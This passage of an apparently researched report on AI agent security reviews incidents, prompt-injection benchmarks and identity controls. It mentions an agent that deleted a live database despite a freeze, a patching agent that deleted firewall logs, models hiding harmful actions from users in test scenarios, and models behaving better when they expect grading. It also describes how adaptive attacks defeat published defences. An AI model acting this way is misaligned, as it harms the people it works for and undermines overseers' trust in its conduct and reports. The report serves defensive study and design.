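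Trend Micro points to a different assumption, that a company can trust the apps its staff connect. Vercel's defences might have stopped an outsider, but the intruder used an employee's access. Vercel also warned that the compromise of the tool's Google connection could affect hundreds of users at many other organisations.

It is debatable whether this was an agent incident. Nobody has shown that Context.ai's model took a wrong action or read a hostile instruction, and a calendar app with an equally powerful token could have led to the same breach. The incident is still relevant to agents because they need access to accounts to do useful work, so a company that adopts many of them will hand out many tokens.

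Afterwards Vercel introduced stronger default settings for environment variables, a team-wide overview of them and a more searchable activity log. These changes better protect customers' stored secrets, but they don't restrict which outside apps an employee can connect. Vercel also published the Context.ai app's identifier and urged administrators of Google accounts to look for it. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

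### Binance's internal AI tool

The largest loss came on 29 October 2026, when thieves stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report, published on 3 November.

The preparation took five months. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and an assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach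 the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that the attackers used the AI tool to reach a token for deploying containers, which is a key for putting new software on the company's servers. Binance has not said how the tool worked, but there are at least two possibilities. If the tool had wider access than the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled, it acted as a confused deputy, and the remedy is to check every request against the rights of the person making it. If it had only the engineer's access, it may have saved the attackers time but gave them nothing the engineer could not already reach, and the remedy is to narrow the engineer's access. In both cases, the company assumed that a request from an employee's computer came from the employee.

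Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The other elements included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and Segal concludes that "None of it required a model". Segal calls the attack the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the fake interviews, but Segal's emphasis on the AI tool does not obviously help sell that system.

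webindia123's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool* (2026) gives the company's response. Binance rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, replaced the compromised devices, revoked credentials and tightened the controls on its wallet service. It promised to cover customers' losses and hired independent security firms to assess what happened. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by early November. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Rebuilding the AI tool could mean anything from issuing new keys to reducing what the tool can reach, and only reduced access would limit the next attacker who gets hold of an employee's computer.

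| Case | Confirmed harm | Assumption that failed | Part played by hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | None | Retrieved email is only information | Central |
| Amazon Q tampering, July 2025 | None | Official code comes from authorised people | Planted in the product |
| Replit, 2025 | Live database deleted | The agent will obey a freeze | None |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Customers' stored settings exposed | Apps that staff connect are safe | None known |
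| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.34 billion taken | An employee's computer speaks for the employee | None known |

Most respondents to NIST ranked indirect prompt injection as the top threat, but nobody has shown that it played a part in any of the three harmful cases. Five cases are too few to prove the ranking wrong, and they include only incidents that were discovered. A stolen password may leave clearer traces than a malicious instruction in an email. Still, detecting hostile text would not have protected companies against these three losses, while narrower access could have reduced the damage in each.

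### What vendors' figures measure

Security companies publish much of the other evidence, and their commercial interest affects which figures they collect and how they describe them.

Cycode writes that OWASP built its list from incidents in real systems, not research projections, but among the examples Cycode's own guide describes in detail, only the Replit deletion involved a confirmed loss. The guide illustrates goal hijack with EchoLeak, which no criminal is known to have used. It cites a research demonstration against Google's Gemini for memory poisoning and research on AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, for unexpected code execution. Its supply-chain example is a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a package that connects agents to MCP servers.

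The guide also mentions that developers had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times and concludes that one bad component compromises every agent that uses it. The download count measures the package's popularity but doesn't show how many intrusions occurred. One developer may download it dozens of times, and many copies may never connect to a hostile server that could exploit the flaw.

Cycode's 2026 report on product security found that 81% of organisations lack full visibility into how AI is used in their software development, and that 65% see increased security risk from AI tools. Cycode quotes both figures in the guide without the number or type of organisations surveyed, so it is hard to know whom they represent. A security manager who knows about 95% of the AI tools in use would still lack full visibility, and so would be counted with one who knows about none. The 65% figure records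 perceived risk, which respondents can report without having had an incident. Neither figure measures how often agents cause harm. They do suggest that many security teams would struggle to list their agents, though Cycode has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the kind of product those teams might buy.

Scans of MCP servers measure only the share of scanned servers that have a known weakness. A scanning company collects the servers it can find, usually public ones, and checks their code or behaviour. The resulting share counts a server that nobody uses the same as one that thousands of companies depend on, and it usually leaves out companies' private servers. Attackers may also be unable to reach a weakness, for example because only authenticated staff can connect. Someone assessing a particular company would need to know which of the flawed servers its agents use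 and what those servers can reach.

Telemetry, the data that security products send back from customers' systems, is closer to real use. But it covers only organisations that bought the product, which may be larger or more worried about security than average. The product also records only what it was designed to detect. An alert may come from a real attack, a harmless document with an odd sentence in it, or a test by the customer's own security team. A vendor's count of a million blocked attempts doesn't show how many would have succeeded without the product, and it excludes the attempts the product missed.

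A vendor could make such figures much more informative by publishing how it chose its sample, how many alerts a person checked and how many led to a loss. Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know which attacks they launched, but the tests lack the realism of a working company.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The public cases came to light because Vercel had to tell customers to replace their keys and because outsiders can trace cryptocurrency transfers. When an agent overwrites supplier records inside a company, the company faces no such pressure to disclose it and may restore the records without telling anyone.

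Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. The nearest thing to a general duty is Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. Amendments have postponed most of the other requirements for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The legal category of high-risk systems includes those used for hiring, so it would probably cover the CV-scoring system in David C's example, but probably not an agent that pays invoices.

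Article 73 requires a provider to report an intrusion only if it caused one of the harms that the Act lists. An attacker could therefore control an agent for months without the provider having anything to report. EchoLeak falls outside the duty for this reason, and the Amazon Q tampering would too. Other laws may apply. European data-protection law, for example, can require a company to disclose a leak of personal data, but the notice need not explain what the agent read or which tools it called.

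Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of what a report on an agent should contain. An ordinary AI system may fail on a single input, whereas an agent's failure can build up over many steps, so they want a record of the whole path:

- the messages, and all the text that the model had in its context at each stage
- what the agent read from memory and wrote to it
- the tools it could have used and the ones it did use
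- the identity it presented with each tool call, and who or what had delegated the task
- the freedom its designers meant it to have, and the freedom it had in practice

In the Binance case, a record of the identity behind each call would show whether the AI tool acted with the engineer's rights or with broader rights of its own. For Replit, the last item would show that the agent was supposed to leave the system alone but could still delete a database.

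Companies may not have this evidence when they need it. The AI Act requires logs to cover a high-risk system's lifetime and to be kept for at least six months, but it does not require entries for tool calls, memory or delegation. If someone planted false bank details in an agent's memory and the agent used them seven months later, the record of how they got there could already be gone. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, so the paper recommends storage that makes tampering difficult or at least detectable.

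More detailed reports can expose sensitive information, because a full record of an agent's context can include personal data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company to make it reveal secrets in the report that follows. They suggest that public reports use broad standard categories instead of a written narrative, with more detail reserved for investigators and courts. This would protect the victim's secrets, but other companies would learn less, since they couldn't work out from an entry like "tool misuse, financial loss" which permission to remove.

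People also need a reason to report incidents. The paper offers as a model European aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and protect the person who reports from punishment. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that employers should similarly promise in advance not to punish employees who report running a malicious file during a job interview, since reporting it means admitting that they were looking for another job. Segal had no information that fear of punishment delayed anything at Binance.

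Threat models also differ on what counts as a security incident. Only some include cases where an agent carries out a dangerous instruction from a trusted employee, as when the patching agent deleted the firewall logs. Two companies with identical events could therefore report different totals. The proposed list is preliminary and rests on expert opinion, so it is not yet clear whether a company could fill it in during a real emergency.

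Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, because no public register counts how many agents are in use or how many tasks they perform. Three harmful cases would be alarming among a few thousand agents with access to live systems, but reassuring among many millions, if these were really the only three.

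## How often do agents fail in security tests?

Security testers know how many attacks they launched, a count that incident reports lack. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieved a stated goal. Published rates for prompt injection range from zero to above 95%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the testers attacked and what they counted, so a rate means little without a description of the test.

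### How a test works

A test of indirect prompt injection starts with a legitimate task, such as paying this week's approved invoices from a mailbox. The tester plants an instruction in one of the emails, for example to send money to another account, and decides beforehand what counts as a successful attack, in this case a completed transfer to that account. After the agent runs, the tester records a security score for whether the attacker's transfer went through and a usefulness score for whether the agent paid the right invoices.

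Neither score means much by itself. An agent that refuses to open any email is safe from attacks sent by email, but it can't do tasks that require reading email. A weak model can also look secure because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task.

*AgentDojo* (June 2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is a test built this way, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat, and its actions change the simulation. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the hostile text is placed where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. A short program then checks whether an email was sent or money moved in the simulation, without using another model to judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as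 an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete it then, its failure to do so under attack isn't evidence that it is secure.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, tested 13 models from six providers with it. But its original attacks were fairly simple, as its creators acknowledged, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too high for the tests to show much difference between them.

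Newer tests also make it harder to score well on usefulness. *StepGuard* (2026) evaluates a guard model that reviews each tool call before the harness runs it. One of its tests, AgentDyn, includes outside text with instructions the agent should follow. For example, an invoice might ask the payer to quote a reference number. A guard that blocked every outside instruction would score well on security but fail this task.

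### The public competition

The most detailed public figures come from a three-week competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of them, or roughly 3%, succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

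The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The harmful action was always close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the attack hidden. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final answer on whether it concealed what had happened. An attack counted as successful only if it passed both checks.

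The headline rates therefore understate how often the agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in about half of those, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. A company may discover a fraudulent payment sooner if the agent mentions it, but is otherwise hardly better off.

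The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but nobody beat it in the other 24. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company would want to know which scenarios its own agent resembles, which it can't learn from an average.

The type of agent made some difference. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call tools, 3.1% against those that operate a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did worst when operating a screen, where attacks succeeded in 16.2% and 1.1% of attempts, respectively.

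More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Safety seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's capability.

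The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These rates are higher than in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, whereas none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model can therefore often use it on other models, so switching models is a poor emergency response to such an attack.

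Some attacks that had worked on a model failed when the researchers replayed them on the same model. Models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so one failed attempt is only weak evidence that a model can resist an attack.

The results are more trustworthy because participants did not know which model they were attacking and most models faced similar numbers of attackers. Hiding the models' identities was important because staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies' models were tested. But participants chose where to spend their effort, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

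Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real outsider would usually have to guess. "Upper bound" seems too strong, because an attacker with more time, skill or computing power could do better. Most of the models also ran with reasoning off, to be fair to models that lack it, and companies may well leave it on. When the researchers replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

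The models in that competition are now old, but Gray Swan has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses. These are closer to what a company buys than a model alone, since a product's harness can block an action that its model proposes.

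### Attackers who adapt

To show that a defence works, developers often run known attacks against it and report how many succeed. This test is easy to run and repeat, but the attacks don't adapt to the defence. A real attacker whose first email fails can write another, and can study the defence if its design is public. The developer may also have used similar attacks to build the defence, in which case the test mainly shows that it works against the kinds of attack it was built to stop.

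In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Attacks on most of these had reported success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods that could learn from its responses, including automated search and a contest with over 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

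Two of the 12 mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. The table gives results for some of the other 10.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
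| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag hostile text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Low failure rates against fixed attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's attacks, which are fixed, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. But participants in Gray Swan's competition beat 13 models, including a version of MetaSecAlign.

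The 95% in this study isn't directly comparable to the 0.5% in the competition, because the competition's rate counts every failed try, while an automated search can fail many times and still count as a success. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, gave them the filter's confidence score after each try. Many real attackers would have neither. The result for MELON suggests that keeping a defense's design secret helps somewhat, but the attack still worked about three times in four without knowledge of the design.

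On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. One person working alone would presumably have succeeded in fewer. Still, a defence that survives an automated attack may fail against a determined person.

Filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a company receives. Nasr and colleagues don't conclude that filters are useless, but they found that stacking several did not solve the problem. Stricter filters also block more legitimate text. A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is sound, because a better attacker might have succeeded. These limits are a reason to design systems so that a successful injection can do little harm.

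### The newest results from developers

Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Some now give separate failure rates for one attack attempt and for many, and the two rates can differ widely.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often attacks on the model succeeded. According to VentureBeat's coverage of the card, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

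These figures also show that the single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate long-run risk. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 95% of cases by the 15th attempt and nearly all by the 200th. They had succeeded in only 78.6% by the 200th, which suggests that some cases fail quickly while others withstand all 200 attempts.

Later Claude models did much better, although the tests differ. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Claude Opus 5 then beat it. The Decoder reports attack success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true success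 rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of agents without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. A model that resists instructions hidden by a stranger may therefore still carry out a harmful request from its own user, like the employee who asked the patching agent to delete the firewall logs.

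OpenAI's most detailed recent figures are for the three models in its GPT-5.6 family, Sol, Terra and Luna. The company tested direct injection with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of those attacks in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, about 75 times the direct rate, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The indirect rates are more relevant to an agent that reads email.

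In September, OpenAI said that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol. The competition paper, a source outside Google, reports that 16% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
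| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | Any success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Any success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Scenarios with a successful attack | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average attack success | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Replayed competition attacks | Attacks that had already beaten some model | 16% |

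The three companies can't be reliably ranked from this table because they used different scenarios, attackers and measures. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is based on giving the attacker 15 attempts, whereas OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over attacks. A company that builds a stronger attacker will report worse figures for the same model, so more careful testing can make a vendor look less secure. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can reach.

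Comparing models from the same company is safer, provided the test stayed the same. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark is probably a real improvement, though some of it could come from familiarity with the attacks. After its first competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models to help make them more robust, and a developer might train later models on them. Gray Swan plans new scenarios for each round, which should limit this effect.

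Companies that rely on such figures have to check them often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 card. A security team that approved an agent based on one model's results may find that its vendor has already replaced the model.

### Failures without an outside attacker

An agent can cause damage without an attacker's involvement, as Replit's did when it deleted a live database. Injection tests don't cover this behaviour. Developers look for it in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend.

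Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably in a test. The card discusses cases in which a model reasons explicitly about how someone will grade it. If a model behaves better when it expects a grade, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in deployment, and a customer has no simple way to correct for the difference.

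## How can an agent's identity and permissions be limited?

No test can guarantee that an agent will refuse every bad instruction, so companies also need to limit what it can do if it accepts one. The first step is to give the agent an identity separate from employees' identities, because a payment system can apply stricter rules to an agent than to an employee only if it can distinguish between them.

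### Why an employee's login is a poor choice

The quickest way to get an agent working is often to give it an employee's login or a permanent key. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, by identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, says this is common and warns that it repeats mistakes companies have made for decades.

If an invoice agent uses a clerk's login, it can do everything the clerk can, perhaps including changing suppliers' bank details and reading contracts, although its job is only to match and pay invoices. Unneeded access is riskier with an agent than with a clerk, because agents work faster and may pursue a goal in ways nobody expected.

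The shared login also makes the logs less useful. The payment system records every payment under the clerk's name, so if one goes to the wrong account, an investigator can't tell from the record whether the clerk or the agent made it. Financial firms often need records that prevent people from plausibly denying what they did, but a clerk who has shared a login can plausibly say the agent made the payment. The same problem arises when an agent runs on a laptop under its user's account.

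A long-lived API key still works after an agent finishes its task. The key is a fixed string that a program sends to gain access to a service, and anyone who has it can use it. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the agent finishes its work on Monday and the key stays valid for a year, a thief has a year to find and use it.

Services outside the company also have trouble identifying authorised agents. The Better Identity Coalition told CAISI that bot-detection systems mostly try to block automation and cannot recognise an agent that has someone's permission. According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the coalition wants reliable ways to distinguish people, authorised agents and malicious bots. An agent that uses a person's login makes this harder because it appears to be a person, as many malicious bots try to.

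### From request to expiry

OpenAI, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving the agent its own identity and granting it narrow, temporary permissions for each task.

The agencies want each agent to have unique cryptographic keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted registry. The company regularly compares the registry with the agents running, and its systems block any unlisted agent. OpenAI would also record the agent's software, which running copy is doing the work, and the task. An investigator could then tell apart two copies of the same invoice agent working for different clerks.

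An agent's credentials should never be exposed to its model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for agent identity, requires this. The harness can hold the credential and attach it after the model proposes a tool call. A hostile email then can't get the model to reveal the credential, because the model never had it. The email might still get the model to propose a false payment, which the harness would send with a valid credential, so the credential's permissions must also be narrow.

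In OpenAI's design, a clerk's request to pay this week's approved invoices creates a task. A token represents the task and is tied to both the clerk and the running agent. It can also state the permitted purpose. As the work proceeds, the harness exchanges this token for credentials limited to the task. One credential might let the agent read purchase orders for ten minutes, and another might let it create payments. Someone who stole the first could not use it to make payments. The company can also refuse an exchange, so that the agent never receives a credential for the system involved.

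The payment system then makes its own check. OpenAI points out that a credential proving which agent is running doesn't prove that anyone gave it this task. It recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect, so the payment system should enforce the payment limit. If only the harness enforced it, anyone who got around the harness could exceed the limit.

When the task ends, the agent's temporary permissions expire and someone reviews any lasting changes. The company can revoke these permissions earlier, for instance if it suspects that an attacker controls the agent.

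The design depends on someone translating the clerk's sentence into precise permissions. Kasselman and colleagues, who call the agent's objective its mission, leave this step outside their framework. But it determines whether the agent can renew the lapsing subscription. A limit on vendor and amount would allow the renewal, but a permission to pay 12 listed invoices would not. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension NIST mentions, can express such detailed permissions, but a person or program still has to compile the list. If the agent's model compiles it from incoming emails, a hostile email could add an invoice.

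### How a token can name both the person and the agent

OAuth, the standard that connected Context.ai to a Vercel employee's account, has an extension called token exchange that can record who asked for an action and who carried it out. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it.

The harness sends a request to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The request contains a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for, and may also contain an actor token, which identifies the agent. It can specify the system the agent wants to use and the actions it wants to take, called scopes. The server checks the tokens and the company's policy, then issues a new token or refuses. For the invoice agent, the new token might contain these fields:

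| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The person the work is for | The clerk |
| act | The party now acting | The invoice agent |
| aud | Where the token is valid | The payment system |
| scope | What it permits | Create payments |
| exp | When it expires | One minute after issue |

Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. If the harness leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the clerk and the payment system can't detect that an agent is involved. The new token can still have narrow permissions and expire quickly, which makes it safer than a shared password, but the logs don't show whether the clerk or the agent acted. A product that supports token exchange may use delegation or impersonation, so a buyer has to ask which one it uses.

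Naming both parties also helps with confused deputies. When the employee outside the IT group asked the patching agent to delete firewall logs, the agent had permission to write to them and the employee presumably did not. A system that received both names could have refused the request by requiring both parties to have permission. The standard makes this rule possible, but each company has to set it.

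An agent can easily request more permissions than it needs. A request that lists several systems and several scopes covers every combination of them. If an agent needs to read contracts and write payments, a single request for both would also include permission to write contracts, which separate requests would avoid.

Revocation is another weak point because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the clerk's token therefore doesn't automatically cancel those derived from it. Some systems do cancel the derived tokens, but the standard doesn't require it. Short lifetimes limit the damage. A stolen one-minute token is soon useless, while one valid for an hour, as in another of the standard's examples, leaves time for many payments.

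Companies with several suppliers may also find the agent's name recorded in different places. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the client_id field, which identifies the software that requested the token, whereas token exchange uses the act field. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegation relationships. Until they have one, anyone searching the logs for everything an agent did will have to check where each product records the agent's name.

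### Permission at every action

When an agent starts, some systems decide what it may do and save that decision. In the agencies' support-desk example, an attacker exploited such saved decisions after compromising a scheduling component. Even without an attack, a saved decision can become outdated if the clerk changes jobs or the company suspends a supplier.

The agencies recommend checking identity and permission again for each request through a central policy decision point, a service that applies the company's current rules. The agent should also supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged call. Kasselman and colleagues add a way for systems to alert one another when someone's access ends or a risk level rises. A system that receives an alert must stop relying on saved permissions.

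A check at every action can still miss a revocation. The payment system can quickly verify a signed token by itself, but the signature stays valid after someone revokes the token. Checking with the authorisation server whether the token is still active catches the revocation, but adds a delay and makes every payment depend on the server being available. Kasselman and colleagues allow both methods. The choice matters little with one-minute tokens, but with hour-long tokens, a revoked agent could keep making payments for most of an hour if the system checks only the signature.

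These checks become more important when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent for help, and the invoice agent passes the payments to a separate payment agent. Under the token exchange standard, the final token can list the whole chain, with the payment agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as an earlier one. Earlier actors are listed for information, but the payment system must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, such as the clerk's name and the scope.

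The payment system therefore can't refuse the payment on the ground that the invoice agent, which passed on the request, had no right to pay. The authorisation server has to impose that limit earlier, when it decides whether one agent may hand work to another and with how much authority. If it doesn't, an agent with few permissions can get a payment made by asking an agent with more, as could happen in the procurement scenario, where other agents' trust grew without review. The log could be used to trace how this happened, but only after the payment had been made.

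The agencies would stop agents from changing their own privileges and require every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Kasselman and colleagues also warn that tools should not forward an agent's token to other services, since it could be stolen from any service that holds it. They recommend exchanging it for a transaction token, valid only for one transaction with fixed details. Someone who stole a transaction token for a $400 payment could not use it to send $40,000.

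Delegation between companies is harder still. The IETF proposal *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026) argues that no existing mechanism lets an outside company establish everything it needs to know without contacting the agent's home organisation at the time of the request. A supplier that receives an order from a customer's agent, for example, would need to know which agent is calling, what authority it has, who granted that authority, through how many intermediaries, and for which person.

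Checking actions one at a time also misses their total, so the payment system needs a separate cap on the sum.

### The state of the standards

Token exchange is an established Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, while the framework by Kasselman and colleagues is still a draft. The framework treats agents as workloads, which are running programs that need their own identities. It shows how existing standards could identify agents, grant them access and record their actions without a new protocol.

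Six people from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta wrote the draft. Several of these companies sell identity products, but the draft relies on open standards that their competitors can also implement.

The minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad support for the work and some complaints. Yaron Sheffer said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and did not explain how its two main groups of standards fit together. Another participant wanted it to cover chains of several agents. Paul Carleton, speaking from experience with MCP, said that how agents should prove their identity came up in every conversation with large companies, and he asked for concrete example deployments.

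By 9 September, the IETF's workload identity working group (WIMSE) had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name, so OpenAI's August guide is out of date in describing it as the work of individuals. The group can still change the draft, which is not a finished standard. Other proposals already build on it. For example, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the framework for platforms that run many agents for each customer.

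A company can start before the draft is finished because many of the standards the draft combines are already in use. The newer parts, including delegation across companies and approval in the middle of a task, are the most likely to change.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) works with companies to build example systems that others can copy. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE asked whether it should build one for agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would focus on agents that companies run and control themselves, which leaves out much of the harder problem of outside agents.

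The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the abstract of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By the middle of that month, the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It was still inviting comments on the project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence" where the concept paper used "AI". The centre had not yet drafted a project description, so companies had no NIST example to copy.

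### When a person must approve

Companies will not want to permit some actions in advance, even for an agent with narrow credentials. The agencies call for human approval of actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They would also require a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, which would have stopped the patching agent.

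OpenAI names changes to production systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. Its checklist includes an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. This check can be automated. For example, a payment system can require a matching purchase order, which also avoids the problem of reviewer fatigue. If a person had to do every check, a customer-service agent would need human approval for most of its work.

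The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has mistaken a hostile email for a valid instruction will probably not request approval. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement among agents is weaker protection than it may appear, because they may all read the same hostile text, and many attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked on more than one model.

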